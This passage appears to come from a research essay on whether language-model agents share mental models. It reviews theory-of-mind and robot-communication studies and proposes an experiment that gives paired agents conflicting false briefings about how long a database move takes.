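This is good evidence that an internal state guides the answer, as the first premise requires. A sceptic may object that the mechanism tracks outdated information in general, not minds, but that may be enough for a team. A tester whose context holds the old time for the database move is much like an outdated photograph, and the agent moving the database needs to keep the old time separate from the new one. Sahin and colleagues also leave open the possibility that models have further mechanisms specific to beliefs.

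The larger limitation is that the model was reading about a character, so the experiment did not test whether two agents working together had matching internal states. Comparing those states would be easier between copies of one model than between different models, whose activations have no shared encoding.

### Understanding a story and adapting to a partner

A model that understands beliefs should still answer correctly after small changes to a story, but early models often failed to. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes sharp drops in performance when researchers made the cupboards in a story transparent, so that a character could see inside. In an earlier study that Sahin and colleagues cite, accuracy on stories chosen to be difficult fell to 9 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for Llama-3.1-70B.

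These failures have more than one explanation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports evidence that many came from a poor grasp of the physical world. A model that fails to infer that someone can see through a transparent bag will get that person's belief wrong, even if it can represent beliefs. This still matters to anyone building a team of agents, because a teammate's belief also depends on what the teammate can see.

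For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude. They wrote new versions of the altered stories so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Changes of wording and detail consistently affected these models less than earlier ones. The researchers attribute this to finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new way of thinking about minds. On the functional view, that greater reliability is what matters.

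But answering a question about Sally is different from deciding what to tell a partner, which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured in their household robots. They took the share of mentioned objects that the sender had seen and the receiver had not, and subtracted the share of such objects among everything the sender had seen. A sender that takes account of what its partner has not seen should score above zero. The robots scored −0.085 when sending a message used up a turn and −0.232 when it did not.

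Part of the poor score comes from the many references to objects that neither robot had seen, which lower the first share but not the second. The published counts allow a rough correction. Among mentioned objects that the sender had seen, 35 per cent were new to the receiver when sending a message used up a turn, and 25 per cent when it did not. If the scores pool all mentions, the shares among all objects the sender had seen, mentioned or not, were about 20 and 31 per cent. So the robots may have favoured objects the receiver had not seen when messages used up a turn, but not when they did not. In the second case, they often repeated nearly identical status updates.

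Predicting a partner well also doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the negotiation game, agents that could see each other's projects misunderstood each other far less than agents that couldn't, but abandoned agreements almost as often. An experiment on shared models therefore needs to score predictions separately from actions and give agents no reason to break agreements.

### Planting false facts

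The third premise is true of most team studies, but the experiments on Hanabi and on attention heads show that better tests are possible. No study here combines their methods in a team that talks. The ConPAct experiments came close by supplying facts and observing the actor's moves, but true facts made the agents both more accurate and more alike. False facts would separate accuracy from similarity, because agents that share a false belief should err together.

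In the online shop, suppose the database takes 40 minutes to move and the move is due at 7:00. The experimenter gives the mover and the tester private briefings that misstate the duration:

- In half the teams, both briefings give the same false number, either 20 or 60 minutes.
- In the other half, one briefing says 20 and the other says 60, assigned at random.

In each group, half of the pairs are two copies of one model and half are two different models. The two agents discuss the schedule, then separately report how long the move takes. After that they can no longer talk, and each receives a notice that the power will go off at 7:30, which neither briefing mentioned. The mover must choose whether to start or postpone the move, and the tester must choose whether to run the tests or keep them off. Each also predicts the other's choice.

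An agent that expects the move to take 20 minutes should go ahead, and one that expects 60 should postpone. Suppose both act on an estimate of 20 minutes, but the move takes 40 and the power fails after 30. Their choices would fit together because they shared an estimate, even though it was wrong.

The teams with different numbers are the most informative. The competing explanations predict:

| Result in teams with different numbers | Only the text matches | Common training | Shared model |
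|---|---|---|---|
| Reports after talking | The same number | The same number, mainly in copies | The same number |
| Predictions of the partner's choice | Often wrong | Right mainly in copies | Right in copies and mixed pairs |
| Choices after the notice | Each follows its own briefing | Compatible mainly in copies | Both follow the agreed number |

The teams with the same number are a check on whether agents act on it. If their choices don't depend on whether they read 20 or 60, the agents are only repeating the number. Another set of teams should do the same task without talking, because any compatibility they achieve can't come from conversation.

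If only pairs of copies succeed, a supporter of the functional view could still say that the copies share a model. The sceptic would reply that their coordination depends on having the same training and would fail with a new partner. The two would then agree about what the agents can do and disagree only about whether to call it a shared model. If mixed pairs also acted on the agreed number, the sceptic would have little basis left for objecting.

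If each condition has 200 teams and about 80 per cent of them make compatible choices, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The experiment could detect a gap of about 8 points or more between copies and mixed pairs. The eight conditions, including the silent ones, would need 1,600 short runs.

The experiment could be extended into a live version of the Sally story. After the team has agreed on 20 minutes, the experimenter would tell only the mover that the true figure is 40 and that the tester has not heard. The mover should postpone, but predict that the tester will keep the tests off. With an open model, researchers could alter the attention heads that signal an outdated belief and see whether the mover's prediction changes, and whether the mover still warns the tester when the channel reopens.
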